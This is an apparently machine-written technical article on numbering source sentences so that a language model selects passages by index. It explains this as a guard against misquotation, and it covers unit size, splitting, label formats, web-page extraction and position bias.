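# Numbered source passages as a guard against hallucination when language models select text

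## Selecting text from a document, and why models misquote it

In index selection, a language model picks out passages of a document by number instead of writing them out. A program splits the document into units, usually sentences, and numbers each one. The model reads the numbered text with a question or an instruction and answers only with the numbers, or indices, of the units it selects. The program then retrieves the stored text for each index, a step called the lookup, and displays it. The displayed text is therefore always in the document's own words, though the model may still pick the wrong passages.

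In the usual alternatives, the model writes the text itself. It either answers in its own words (free-text generation) or is told to reproduce passages exactly (verbatim copying). Both can produce hallucination, which here means text that the model wrongly presents as coming from the source or supported by it.

Much of the work people do with documents involves selecting text from them. Quoting is the simplest case. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (Amar, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) surveys several others that researchers had mostly studied separately. Extractive summarization selects a document's most important sentences and joins them together. Evidence finding looks for sentences that support or refute a claim, such as sentences in medical abstracts on whether the steroid dexamethasone lowers the risk of bleeding after surgery. Citing is similar, but the claim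 is a statement in an answer that a model has already generated, and the citation points to the text said to support it.

Web-page cleaning falls outside their survey but is the same kind of task: keeping the article and dropping what surrounds it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the 2019 paper that introduced Google's T5 model, describes most of the text in a large web archive as gibberish or boilerplate such as menus and error messages. Its cleaning rules were crude. One kept only the lines that ended in a full stop or similar mark, which must also have removed most headings.

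### One question, three kinds of answer

Take a short medicine leaflet, invented for illustration, with its sentences numbered:

1. Adults take one 5 mg tablet each morning.
2. Do not exceed 10 mg in a day.
3. This limit does not apply to patients under specialist care.
4. The tablets may cause dizziness.
5. If it lasts more than two days, call the clinic.
6. Store below 25°C.

A patient asks, "What is the most I can take in a day?" Sentence 2 gives the limit and sentence 3 restricts it, so a good answer needs both.

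| Method | What the model writes | What the patient reads |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text generation | You can take up to 10 mg a day, which is two tablets, unless your doctor says otherwise. | The model's text |
| Verbatim copying | Do not exceed 10 mg in a day. This limit does not apply to patients under specialist care. | The model's text |
| Index selection | 2, 3 | Sentences 2 and 3, as stored by the program |

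The free-text answer is arguably the most helpful because it works out the number of tablets, which the leaflet leaves to the patient. But it also changes "under specialist care" to "unless your doctor says otherwise", an exception that covers far more people. The copied answer happens to be exact, but the patient cannot tell, because a copy with 20 mg in place of 10 mg would look just as much like a quotation. Index selection displays the same two sentences without the model having to write the number 10.

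### How a model writes a "quotation"

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, set out the standard procedure. At step *i* the model computes

p(y_i | x_1, …, x_T, y_1, …, y_{i−1}),

the probability of each possible next token y_i, given the T tokens of the input and everything it has written so far. The system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Some systems always take the most probable token instead of drawing at random. T5 chose from a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, and all 32,000 stayed available at every step, whether or not the document contained them.

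The document only shifts the probabilities of the tokens the model may produce next. When a model copying sentence 2 of the leaflet has reached "Do not exceed", the token for 10 should be by far the most probable, because the leaflet has 10 at that point, but the tokens for 20 and 5 keep some probability. The model is generating a new sentence, and no step in the procedure compares it with the leaflet, so the two may not match. An instruction to quote exactly is more input, and it too only shifts the probabilities. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) write in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that generative models "have no explicit mechanism to refer to their input".

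Small chances of error add up over a long passage. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives the correct next token a probability of 99.9% at every step, and that the system samples tokens according to the model's probabilities. It will then copy a 200-token passage exactly with probability 0.999^200, or about 82%. Always choosing the most probable token would remove this source of error, but it would not help where the wrong token is the most probable one. This can happen when the document has a misprint or an unusual figure and the ordinary version appeared thousands of times in the training data.

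Models often copy text very well, partly because they develop attention heads, components that look back at earlier tokens, that specialise in copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds working in parallel. Token induction heads copy the exact next token. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, and the model relies on them for tasks such as translation. The researchers then disabled the 32 strongest token induction heads in Llama-2-7b, a small open model, and had it copy a sentence from Nabokov. The intact model had copied the sentence exactly, but the altered one dropped the phrase "not without pleasure", changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and moved the "opalescent light" to the end. In the same test, a Llama-3 model rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression meant to do the same job.

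This experiment altered the model itself, and it does not establish that everyday misquotations arise in the same way. But it helps explain why a model that fails to copy exactly can produce a fluent paraphrase, which is much harder to notice than garbled text. Drawing on earlier studies, Semin and colleagues report that models told to copy a text also tend to "fix" it by correcting typing errors, changing capitals and even correcting factual errors. An editor might welcome these changes, but for someone who needs to know what the document says, a silently corrected dose is a misquotation.

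### Four errors, two of them about wording

Professional writers have published misquotations produced by language models. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article, and it then dismissed Benj Edwards, the co-author who had supplied the quotations. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), Edwards had wanted "relevant verbatim source material" from an engineer's blog post. When the first AI tool refused to process the post, he pasted it into ChatGPT to find out why. He mistook ChatGPT's paraphrase for the engineer's words and did not check it against the post. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a New York Times correction explaining that a remark attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI summary of his views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation". Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future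 of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that his own book contained 26 faulty quotations after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

Misquotation is only part of what can go wrong when a model selects text, and it helps to keep four errors apart.

Invented text has no counterpart in the document. A model asked for the leaflet's warnings might include "Do not drink alcohol while taking these tablets", a sentence that appears in many leaflets but not in this one.

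An altered copy is a real passage that the model has changed. The change may be harmless, such as a corrected typing error, or it may affect a dose limit such as "Do not exceed 20 mg in a day".

When a model chooses the wrong passage, the text is real and exact but does not answer the question. Sentence 1 gives the usual dose, so a patient who asked for the maximum and got sentence 1 would conclude that the maximum was 5 mg.

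Omission leaves out something that belongs in the answer, which can make an excerpt misleading even when every word is correct. For example, a patient under specialist care who reads only sentence 2 would wrongly think its limit applies to them.

Index selection directly prevents only invented text and altered copies, provided that the program stores the text unchanged and rejects any index that doesn't match a unit. A model can express a wrong choice or an omission as easily in numbers as in words. Numbering might make a model choose better or worse, but this effect has to be measured because it can't be inferred from the design.

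Two measures describe the quality of the selection. Precision is the share of the selected text that belongs in the answer, and recall is the share of the text belonging in the answer that the model selected. Suppose the model answers the patient's question with sentences 1, 2 and 4, where the right answer is 2 and 3. Only sentence 2 is correct, so precision is 1/3 (one of the three selected) and recall is 1/2 (one of the two needed). Wrong choices lower precision, and omissions lower recall. Researchers often combine the two into a single score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.4 here. Amar and colleagues count tokens instead of sentences, so that a long sentence weighs more than a short one.

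Both measures assume a list of right answers, and that list can be too narrow. In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020) trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and give the numbers of the sentences that supported its answer. They then examined 50 cases in which its choice of sentences fell short of a perfect score. In 44% of these, the sentences were adequate evidence but differed from the set that human annotators had marked. In 30%, the model had returned all the annotators' sentences plus others. The evidence was inadequate in 16%. In 4%, the model had given a number that matched no sentence in the input, and in the remaining 6%, the input had been cut off before the relevant sentences. These are shares of the imperfect cases, not error rates for the system, but they give an idea of what can still go wrong when the model doesn't write the evidence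 itself.

### From pointing to writing and back

The lack of a link between output and input is fairly recent. Models such as BERT, from 2018, make a prediction for each token of the input, so a label like "part of the answer" is attached to a particular word from the start. Other models select by pointing to positions in the input. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) introduced a design that gives every input position *j* a score u_j at each step, and picks position *j* with probability exp(u_j) ÷ (exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_n)). The model can choose only among the *n* input positions. The paper applied this design to geometric problems, such as finding which of a set of points form its outer boundary. It noted that a model could write out the points' coordinates instead, but its answers would then not map back to the inputs exactly. Copied quotations have a similar problem.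 Pointing did not guarantee a correct choice, and with 50 points, the network got the whole boundary right in 72.6% of cases. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) applied the idea to questions about a text. The better version of its model predicted just two positions, where the answer starts and where it ends, and took everything in between from the passage.

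T5 and its successors gave up this link by treating every task as writing text. One model could now translate, summarise and answer questions, but it wrote out even those answers that appeared word for word in the passage. Narang and colleagues had T5 write out its supporting evidence, then searched the input for a match and ignored whatever they could not find, which they say was rare. Later the same year, Lakhotia and colleagues replaced the written evidence with sentence markers, so the model selected its evidence by index. Token-level F1 was between 3.4 and 27.7 points higher across their five datasets than when the same small model wrote the sentences out. Pires, de Souza and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Extracting Information from Registration and Legal Documents*, used numbered sentence tokens to make answers traceable. Their model extracted details such as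 the floor area of a flat from Brazilian property records, where a figure could occur more than once, so an auditor needed to know which occurrence the model had used. The model put a sentence number before each answer but still wrote the answer itself. The average share of exactly correct answers was 89.4% with sentence numbers and the original wording added, and 89.5% without them. In 2025, Amar and colleagues described splitting a text into sentences and asking a model for the indices as a typical approach, at least where whole sentences are enough.

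## Splitting and labelling the document

Before a model can answer with indices, a program has to extract clean text from the file, split it into units and label each unit in the prompt with a unique index. The program also keeps a table outside the model that links each index to its stored text, so the model's output can't change that text.

In *EfficientTextHandler*, Aschen shares a short program for dividing a document into chapters. It wraps each line in a numbered HTML tag, such as `<div id="div-id-12">`. The model returns the numbers of a chapter's first and last lines, and the program fetches everything in between. The program doesn't store the original lines separately. It searches the labelled text for each opening tag and takes whatever comes before the next `</div>`, so a source line containing `</div>` would be cut short with no error message. Keeping the original lines in a list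 and fetching them by position would avoid this.

### Why the model has to see the labels

Language models count badly, so they are unreliable at identifying passages in unmarked text by position, such as "the fourth sentence" or "characters 120 to 180". Semin and colleagues explain that a model has information about the relative positions of tokens but no direct access to their numbers, and learns only indirectly how many characters a token contains. They call the positions it gives "informed guesses".

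In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models texts of 200 to 500 words and asked for the characters between two stated positions. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, returned exactly the right characters in 6.75% of cases, even with four worked examples in the prompt. It could handle some other character-level tasks, scoring 89% at finding how many single-character edits separate two strings. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may well count better, but visible labels make the counting unnecessary.

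Finding a visible label is much easier. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) numbered every sentence at both ends, as in "[4] The tablets may cause dizziness. [4]", and asked a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, for a sentence by its number. With the passage in the prompt, the model reproduced the right sentence exactly in 97% of cases. When it had to recall the passage from training, it succeeded in 34.5%, mostly with first sentences.

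Labels don't remove every error. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to edit code by giving the numbers of the lines to change. In the most compact format, adding line numbers to the input raised the average success rate from 14.1% to 31.1%. In a format that also repeated three lines around each change, it rose from 33.2% to 37.7%. The model reached 57.1% by rewriting all the code. Editing is harder than selecting, since the model must also write the new code and get the line counts right, but the result suggests that a model may still mishandle numbers it can see. Semin and colleagues add that inserted numbers interrupt the natural flow of the text, which may itself make the model perform worse.

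### How large a unit should be

A unit can be as small as a word. *ANNOTARES* (2026) numbers each word in sentences from German statutes so that a model can mark which words state a legal condition. One example sentence needs 21 labels, including one for the full stop. The numbering restarts in every sentence, so identifying a word takes both a sentence number and a word number. Labelling every word allows very precise selection, but a ten-page document would need thousands of labels.

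Small units also lose context. Sentence 5 of the medicine leaflet is "If it lasts more than two days, call the clinic." The model has the whole leaflet and can work out that "it" means dizziness, but a patient who is shown only sentence 5 cannot. Larger units can include irrelevant text. The answer to the question about the maximum dose is in sentences 2 and 3. If the program had numbered the leaflet in pairs of sentences, even the best selection would include sentences 1 and 4, which are irrelevant.

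In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of unit size in the looser setting, where a model writes an answer and cites numbered units beside each statement. They divided the same long documents into units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the model always read the whole document. Since larger units bring more text into each citation, they compared statements whose citations covered about the same number of sentences in total. In all 16 combinations of four models and four ranges of citation length, the best unit was larger than the smallest available, and in 12 of them it was four or eight sentences long. For Llama-70B, with 8 to 15 sentences cited, the F1 score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with units of eight.

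Larger units may help because models usually find the right part of a document but not its exact edges, and a larger unit is more likely to include the evidence when the model's choice is slightly off. Very large units surround the evidence with so much other text that the model starts to miss it. The best size also depended on the task. When Llama-70B cited 16 to 31 sentences, the best unit was 16 sentences for summaries of government reports, whose evidence comes in long continuous passages, and four sentences for questions that combine separate facts.

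However, the scoring favours large units. It counts a unit as correct if any part of it is relevant, so a 16-sentence unit with one useful sentence gets full marks for precision. Wang and colleagues respond that recall, which they judge on all the cited text together, peaked below the largest size in 15 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence against very large units, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage over single sentences comes from the lenient scoring. The scoring less easily explains another of their findings, that when models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for one statement, only 30–39% of those sentences were relevant. Even so, the irrelevant text in large units is a drawback when a program displays whole units to a reader, and single sentences remain a reasonable choice for short quotations.

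### Where splitting goes wrong

A simple splitter ends a sentence wherever a full stop comes before a space and a capital letter. It would cut "Ask Dr. Patel before taking more than 10 mg" into "Ask Dr." and "Patel before taking more than 10 mg". Better splitters, such as the one in the NLTK software library that Zhu and colleagues used, handle common abbreviations but can still split sentences in the wrong place after specialist ones.

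Lists and tables are harder to split because their parts depend on text elsewhere. A list that begins "Do not take these tablets if you" may continue with "are pregnant" and "have liver disease". If each item becomes a separate unit, it loses the warning. A table row such as "Children 2.5 mg 5 mg" can't be interpreted without the column headings that show which figure is the usual dose and which is the maximum.

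PDF files add line breaks wherever the printed lines end. If a leaflet says "Patients with kidney disease should not take more than 5 mg in a day" and the printed line ends after "not", a program that treats each line as a unit will store "take more than 5 mg in a day" as a separate unit. A model could select that unit, and the lookup would return its exact words, which are a dangerous instruction without the start of the sentence.

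Splitting a document into units that are too large limits how accurate any selection can be. Suppose the answer is *r* words long and lies inside a single unit of *n* words. The model can select the whole unit, for a recall of 1 and a precision of *r*/*n*, or leave it out and miss the answer. Its best possible F1, counted in words, is therefore 2*r* ÷ (*n* + *r*), which is 0.4 for a 10-word answer in a 40-word unit. Units that are too small set no such limit, because the model can select every piece of the answer, but each extra piece is another it might miss.

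A model cannot select text that was lost during extraction. *TRACER* (2026) requires that the numbered sentences, joined in order, restore the full text. It applies this rule to a model's own response, but a program can run the same test on a source document by joining all the stored units and comparing the result with the original text. This would catch much of the missing text, as well as duplicated text, but not a cut in the wrong place, because "Ask Dr." and "Patel before taking more than 10 mg" still join to form the original sentence.

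### Web pages: IndexLM and Dripper

HTML tags already mark the headings, paragraphs and lists on web pages, so a program need not rely on punctuation to split the text. But the markup is bulky. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction*, cite a median page size of about 870 kilobytes, or roughly 223,000 tokens, most of it scripts and styling. They built a system around IndexLM, a model trained to return the indices of relevant blocks.

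Their program first removes scripts, styling and comments. A few websites store their actual text inside scripts, so it moves any text it finds there to the end. It then goes through the page's nested elements in order. An element such as a paragraph or heading usually becomes one block. If an element contains both its own text and smaller blocks, its own text becomes one block and the program handles the smaller ones separately. It removes the addresses from links but keeps their visible words, and it keeps images only if they have captions. It then writes each block on its own line in the form `[i] <tag>contents</tag>`, where `[i]` is the block's label.

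The program splits any overlong block into sentences and, if necessary, into groups of words. It records which block each piece came from, its place in the sequence and the total number of pieces, so it can rejoin them later. If the whole page is too long for the model, the program divides the numbered blocks into batches, runs the model on each and merges the results. The blocks are numbered before they are divided into batches, so block 212 has the same label whichever batch it falls into.

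*Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps two copies of each page, one for the model to read and one for looking up the blocks it selects. The program cleans both copies in the same way, cuts them at the same places, and gives matching blocks the same number, called `_item_id`. It then removes more markup and some of the longer text from the model's copy, which averages 6,960 tokens, against 44,590 for the raw page. The lookup copy keeps each block's full text and structure. The model labels every numbered block "main" or "other", and the program assembles the article from the "main" blocks of the lookup copy.

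Dripper keeps tables and lists whole where it can, so figures stay with their headings. This makes the units very uneven, ranging from a single word to a 2,000-word article. A model could classify hundreds of menu items correctly and still lose the article by misjudging that one large block. This is partly why Liu and colleagues score the extracted text rather than the number of correct blocks.

The cleaning may also remove wanted content. Dripper removes elements whose names contain words such as "nav", "footer" or "header", so it would presumably remove a headline inside an element named "article-header". No later step could restore the headline, because the program cleans both copies this way.

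The copy the model reads and the copy the program uses to look up its answers must match. Suppose the model reads all six sentences of the leaflet, but the lookup copy has lost sentence 1, and the program has numbered the remaining five from 1. The model correctly answers 2 and 3, but the patient sees the original sentences 3 and 4: "This limit does not apply to patients under specialist care. The tablets may cause dizziness." A check for invalid indices would miss the error, because both indices exist and both sentences are genuine. Liu and colleagues clean both copies identically to prevent such a mismatch. Writing the labels into the page once and making both copies from the labelled version would be safer still.

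### What a label should look like

Consecutive numbers are short and make it easy to select a range, such as "3–5" for three sentences. With several documents, the program can add a document label, as in A-2 for the second sentence of document A. In both formats, a slip usually produces another valid label. If a model writes 47 instead of 41 in a document of 300 sentences, it selects a real but wrong sentence.

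Random strings make miswritten labels easier to catch. Four characters drawn from upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits allow 62⁴, or about 14.8 million, combinations. If 300 of these are in use, a string written at random has about a 1 in 49,000 chance of matching a unit's label. Random strings don't help when the model picks the wrong passage and copies its label correctly. They also use more tokens than sequential numbers and don't show which unit comes next.

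Some code-editing tools label each line with its number and a short hash, a code computed from the line's content that usually changes when the content does. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher Can Bölük (_can1357, 2026) uses labels such as `2:f1`. Many editing tools make the model reproduce the old text exactly before replacing it. With these labels, the model only has to name the line, and the tool rejects the edit if the hash no longer matches the line's content.

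In tests on 16 models, most did at least as well with this format as with exact replacement. Grok Code Fast 1 had the largest gain, completing 68.3% of tasks with this format compared with 6.7% with the patch, a third format that lists changes in a strict notation. The tasks were code repairs, so the scores don't measure how well a model selects passages.

The programmer antirez uses a similar format with a four-character hash, which takes 2.5 tokens on average. For 300 units, the hashes would add about 750 tokens to the prompt, a small addition for most documents.

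| Format | Label of sentence 2 | If the model miswrites it | If someone inserts a sentence above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive number | 2 | Usually selects another sentence | Now belongs to another sentence |
| Document and number | A-2 | Usually selects another sentence | Now belongs to another sentence |
| Random string | Q8fA | Usually matches nothing | Still correct, if the table keeps old labels |
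| Number and hash | 2:f1 | Usually fails the check | Usually fails the check |

### Clashes with the source text

Documents often contain numbers that look like labels. Wikipedia articles have bracketed footnote markers, and statutes and medical guidelines number their own paragraphs. If a sentence ends with footnote "[3]" and the program also labels its units `[1]`, `[2]` and `[3]`, the model may return the footnote number instead of the unit's label. Adding a prefix to the labels makes this less likely. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) uses labels such as `SENT_2`, which few documents contain. A program can also search the source for its label pattern beforehand and switch to another pattern if it finds a match.

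The position of the label also matters. *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (2026) puts a bracketed number after each sentence and asks the model where the topic changes, which works because the numbers mark boundaries. When the model is selecting sentences instead, a number between two of them could seem to belong to either, so it is clearer to put each unit on its own line, starting with its label, as IndexLM does.

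When a program looks up passages in a separate table, source text that resembles a label can mislead the model but can't corrupt the lookup. A program that searches the labelled text instead, as Aschen's does, could return a source line containing a convincing copy of a label as if it were a separate unit.

### When the document changes

Labels can retrieve the wrong text if someone edits the document after the model has read it. If a new edition of the leaflet opens with an extra sentence and the program rebuilds its table, index 2 will retrieve "Adults take one 5 mg tablet each morning." The simplest protection is to save the version the model read and look up labels only in that version. The excerpt will then match what the model read, though it may be out of date.

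Hashes can detect changes but occasionally miss one. The editing tool *pi hashline edit* allows hashes of two to four characters. With an alphabet of 16 characters, a changed line has a 1 in 256 chance of keeping the same two-character hash, and a 1 in 65,536 chance of keeping the same four-character hash. A hash computed from the content alone is also the same for every copy of a repeated sentence. Including the line number distinguishes the copies, but then inserting a line changes all the hashes below it. *pi-better-edit* (rianico, 2026) instead gives each line a unique four-character label that stays the same through later edits. Bölük's own tool, oh-my-pi, later became stricter and now accepts labels only if the entire file is unchanged.

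Discarding everything after a small edit is wasteful. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) describes a search agent that keeps excerpts from code files and, before each new search, receives a list of the line ranges that have changed. It can keep using excerpts from outside those ranges. However, reusing old material risks combining old and new parts into something false. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) reports a case in which an edit had renamed a function. The search tool returned the new code that called the function, together with a link to the function's old name. Each part was correct for its own version of the code, but the combination matched neither version. A leaflet excerpt could similarly pair last year's dose limit with this year's exceptions.

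Tools differ in how they handle a label that no longer matches its passage. *NaturalEdit* (2025), a system that links summaries to code, searches for the moved passage by its position in the program's structure, its name and a hash of its content. If it can't find the passage, it marks the summary as outdated. *pi hashline edit* rejects the edit and supplies fresh labels, and never moves a label to a similar line. For quotations, rejection is the better default, because the most similar sentence in a new edition may give the same instruction with a different dose.

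## How the model chooses indices, and where the choice fails

To answer with indices, a model has to decide which passages meet the request and give the correct number for each one. It can choose the right passages and still write the wrong numbers.

### Matching labels to sentences

Researchers call the ability to track which things in a text belong together "binding". The best evidence on how models do this comes from texts about people and objects, not numbered sentences, so it only suggests how models might choose indices.

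Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. They concluded that the model attaches an internal marker, or binding ID, to each pair, so that Alice and France share one marker and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's marker.

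To test this, they altered the internal activity of LLaMA-30B, an open model, to swap the two countries' markers without changing the words. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, as it would if the model now matched each person with the other's country. Swapping the people's markers as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random changes had almost no effect.

Those texts had only two pairs, whereas Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of 20 groups, such as people and the food they love. They found three mechanisms. To answer who loves pie, a model can use the position of the clause that mentions pie, look up the name bound to the word "pie", or follow a direct pointer to the name. The position signal was strong at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers in their main experiment, and many of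 the answers that no mechanism predicted were close to the position it indicated. The other two mechanisms were more precise and usually compensated for its weakness there.

If models find sentence labels in a similar way, they should make more mistakes in the middle of long documents, and when they choose wrongly, they should often pick the label of a neighbouring sentence.

### Slips to a neighbouring number

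*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) measured slips of this kind. The test used a transcript of 2,772 sentences from the US Congress, with start and end times in milliseconds for each sentence. Six models from the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 families had to return the times for a given quotation. The times work as labels, though they are much longer than ordinary indices.

When the transcript was in JSON and the quotation came after it, 12–16% of answers were off by exactly one sentence. The rate was about 5% when each sentence was written before its timestamps and the quotation came before the transcript. In the JSON version, moving the quotation to the front alone raised accuracy by 14–16 percentage points for passages of two to five sentences, and by about 3 points for single sentences. This suggests putting the question before the document for index selection.

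The results also suggest that the usual layout, in which each line starts with its label, may not be the best one. In a separate test of text layouts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, McCammon again got the best results with the sentence before its times, possibly because a model processes text from left to right and so reaches a label at the start of a line before the sentence it refers to. The result may not apply to short indices. Labelling each sentence at both ends, as Zhu and colleagues did, would avoid the choice but use a few more tokens.

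### Classifying every text or listing indices

In *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) tested how well models combine judging with labelling. They took six standard classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, which topic a news story belongs to, or whether two sentences mean the same thing, and put between 3 and 100 problems into each prompt. The model either classified each text in turn or listed the indices of the texts in each class, which requires the same judgements.

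The seven models were Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They were only slightly less accurate when classifying many texts at once than when classifying one at a time, averaging 72.3% and 75.5%. Listing the indices of the texts in each class was much harder. Compared with classifying the same batch, accuracy was 12.1 points lower when the model listed the indices for all the classes in one answer, and 32.0 points lower when it had a separate prompt for each class. The models nearly always did much worse at listing indices even with three or five texts, so long documents can't be the main cause.

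The researchers then replaced each news story with the name of its topic, so the models no longer had to classify the stories themselves. Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 now listed the indices almost perfectly. They could classify texts and list indices separately, but they did worse when they had to do both at once.

The 32-point gap probably overstates the problem for ordinary index selection, because a text counts as correct only if the model lists it under the right class and no other. Suppose there are two classes, and the model is right about a text 85% of the time in each prompt. If the errors are independent, it will be right in both prompts only 72% of the time. A request for relevant sentences needs only one list. This objection applies less to the 12.1-point gap, because the lists the model has already written are in its context, though it can still put a text in two lists or leave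 it out.

A program could avoid the problem by asking the model for a verdict on every unit, as Dripper does with the blocks of a web page. This makes the output longer, because a document of 300 sentences needs 300 verdicts even if only two sentences are relevant.

### LaMSUM: all the odd numbers

Chhikara, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *LaMSUM*, report a failure in which the models seem not to have judged the texts at all. Their system summarises reports of sexual harassment posted on a public platform by selecting whole posts, to keep the victims' own words. In one test, the researchers numbered the posts and asked the models for only the numbers of the best ones, for example the 50 best out of 100. The models returned all the odd numbers or all the even numbers.

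All of these numbers are valid, so the lookup would return 50 genuine posts. A reader could not tell that the selection was arbitrary.

The evidence is thin, however. The observation appears in a short appendix passage that omits which models failed and how often. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, all small models from 2024, and there seems to be no published replication on newer models.

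The task may also have made such an answer more likely. The best half of 100 similar posts is hard to identify, and even the three experts who wrote the reference summaries agreed only moderately. The answer is also long, and the model generates each number based on those it has already written. After 1, 3, 5 and 7, it is likely to write 9 whatever post 9 contains. Choosing every odd number also gives exactly the 50 posts requested. A model has much less opportunity to fall into a pattern when it is asked for the two or three sentences that answer a question.

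Chhikara and colleagues concluded that the model should return the text of the posts instead of their numbers. Their program then matches each returned post to the most similar original. Returning text brings back the copying errors that index selection avoids, and the models still followed patterns. When asked to write out all the posts in order of importance, they sometimes kept the original order or reversed it. This suggests the long, vague task was at least part of the problem.

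### Shuffling and voting

LaMSUM also addresses position bias, the tendency to favour units in certain places, such as the start of the text. The program divides the posts into groups of 100 and puts each group into three different random orders. The model selects 50 posts from each order, and the program combines the three selections by vote. The process repeats with the winning posts until only 50 remain.

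The simplest vote counts how many of the three selections include each post. Proportional approval voting, which gave the best results, is designed to draw on all three selections. In its standard form, a selection earns 1 point for the first of its posts to win a place, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the program looks for the set of winners with the highest total. Shuffling and voting brought the summaries closer to the experts' with all four models. Using more than three orders did not help much. In 60 comparisons with groups of 100, three orders gave the best result in 35, five orders in 12 and seven orders in 13.

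The same method works with indices, as long as the program records each shuffled order so that it can trace number 7 back to the right post. But voting doesn't help if the model returns the odd numbers every time. After shuffling, each run would select a random half of the posts, and every post would have a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three votes, regardless of its content. Two such runs would share about 25 of their 50 posts, so an overlap that low is a warning sign.

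Shuffling also suits continuous text less well than separate posts. In a leaflet, for example, "This limit does not apply to patients under specialist care" is hard to interpret when shuffling has separated it from the sentence before it.

### Long lists and early positions

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on related tasks, in which they had to pick the one correct item from a numbered list. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right in 98.5% of cases with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. The open model Qwen3-30B fell to about 9% with 640. The loss depends heavily on the task. When the candidates were passages for answering general questions, Qwen3-30B fell only from 99.3% with 5 candidates to 91.2% with 160.

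Prompt length explains little of this. When Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text but no new candidates, accuracy on the general questions stayed about the same or rose, and accuracy on the medical task fell by at most 8.5 points.

Part of the problem was that the models favoured early candidates. The correct answers were spread evenly through the lists, but with 160 candidates on the medical task, Qwen3-30B took 46% of its answers from the first fifth of the list, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B took 81%. When the researchers reversed the numbering, so that the first candidate had the highest index, the models still favoured the early candidates. This shows that they were responding mainly to position, not to low numbers.

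Other recent results differ on how strongly position affects the choice. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) had models choose promising materials from a list. On a dataset of steels, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions when given the whole list, but the bias was much weaker when it was given small batches. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested multiple-choice questions and sets of documents in five languages, and found GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 much less affected by position than smaller models. A model that shows little position bias with a few options may still neglect the end of a list of hundreds.

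Lin and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. One split the candidates into small groups and had the model choose a winner from each, then choose among the winners. The other combined answers from several shuffled orders. Each raised accuracy by about 20 points with 160 candidates. Splitting is safer for a continuous document because each group can be a run of consecutive sentences.

### Favourite numbers

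Models may also prefer certain labels regardless of the text attached to them. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked models for a number between 1 and 30. Among the valid answers, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 79%, while Qwen3-8B gave 15 about 53% and 17 about 47%. These numbers had no text attached, so the experiment doesn't show that either model would pick sentence 17 over a more relevant one. Such a preference is most likely to matter when several units seem equally good.

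In multiple-choice questions, it has been hard to separate the effect of an option's label from the effect of its position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that removing labels such as A and B noticeably reduced the bias in most models. It also presented a shuffling experiment as evidence that position mattered little. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated that experiment and found it inconclusive because the results varied so much between models. A developer can test a system by keeping the sentences in order and giving them new labels. If the model then selects different sentences, the labels are affecting its choice.

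### Stopping too soon

When several units are relevant, models tend to select too few. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 multiple-choice questions that each have at least two correct options. The best of 27 models, OpenAI's o3, selected exactly the right set in only 41.8% of cases. Nearly all the models selected too few options, and the shortfall grew with the number of correct ones. Llama 3.1 70B selected about one too few on average.

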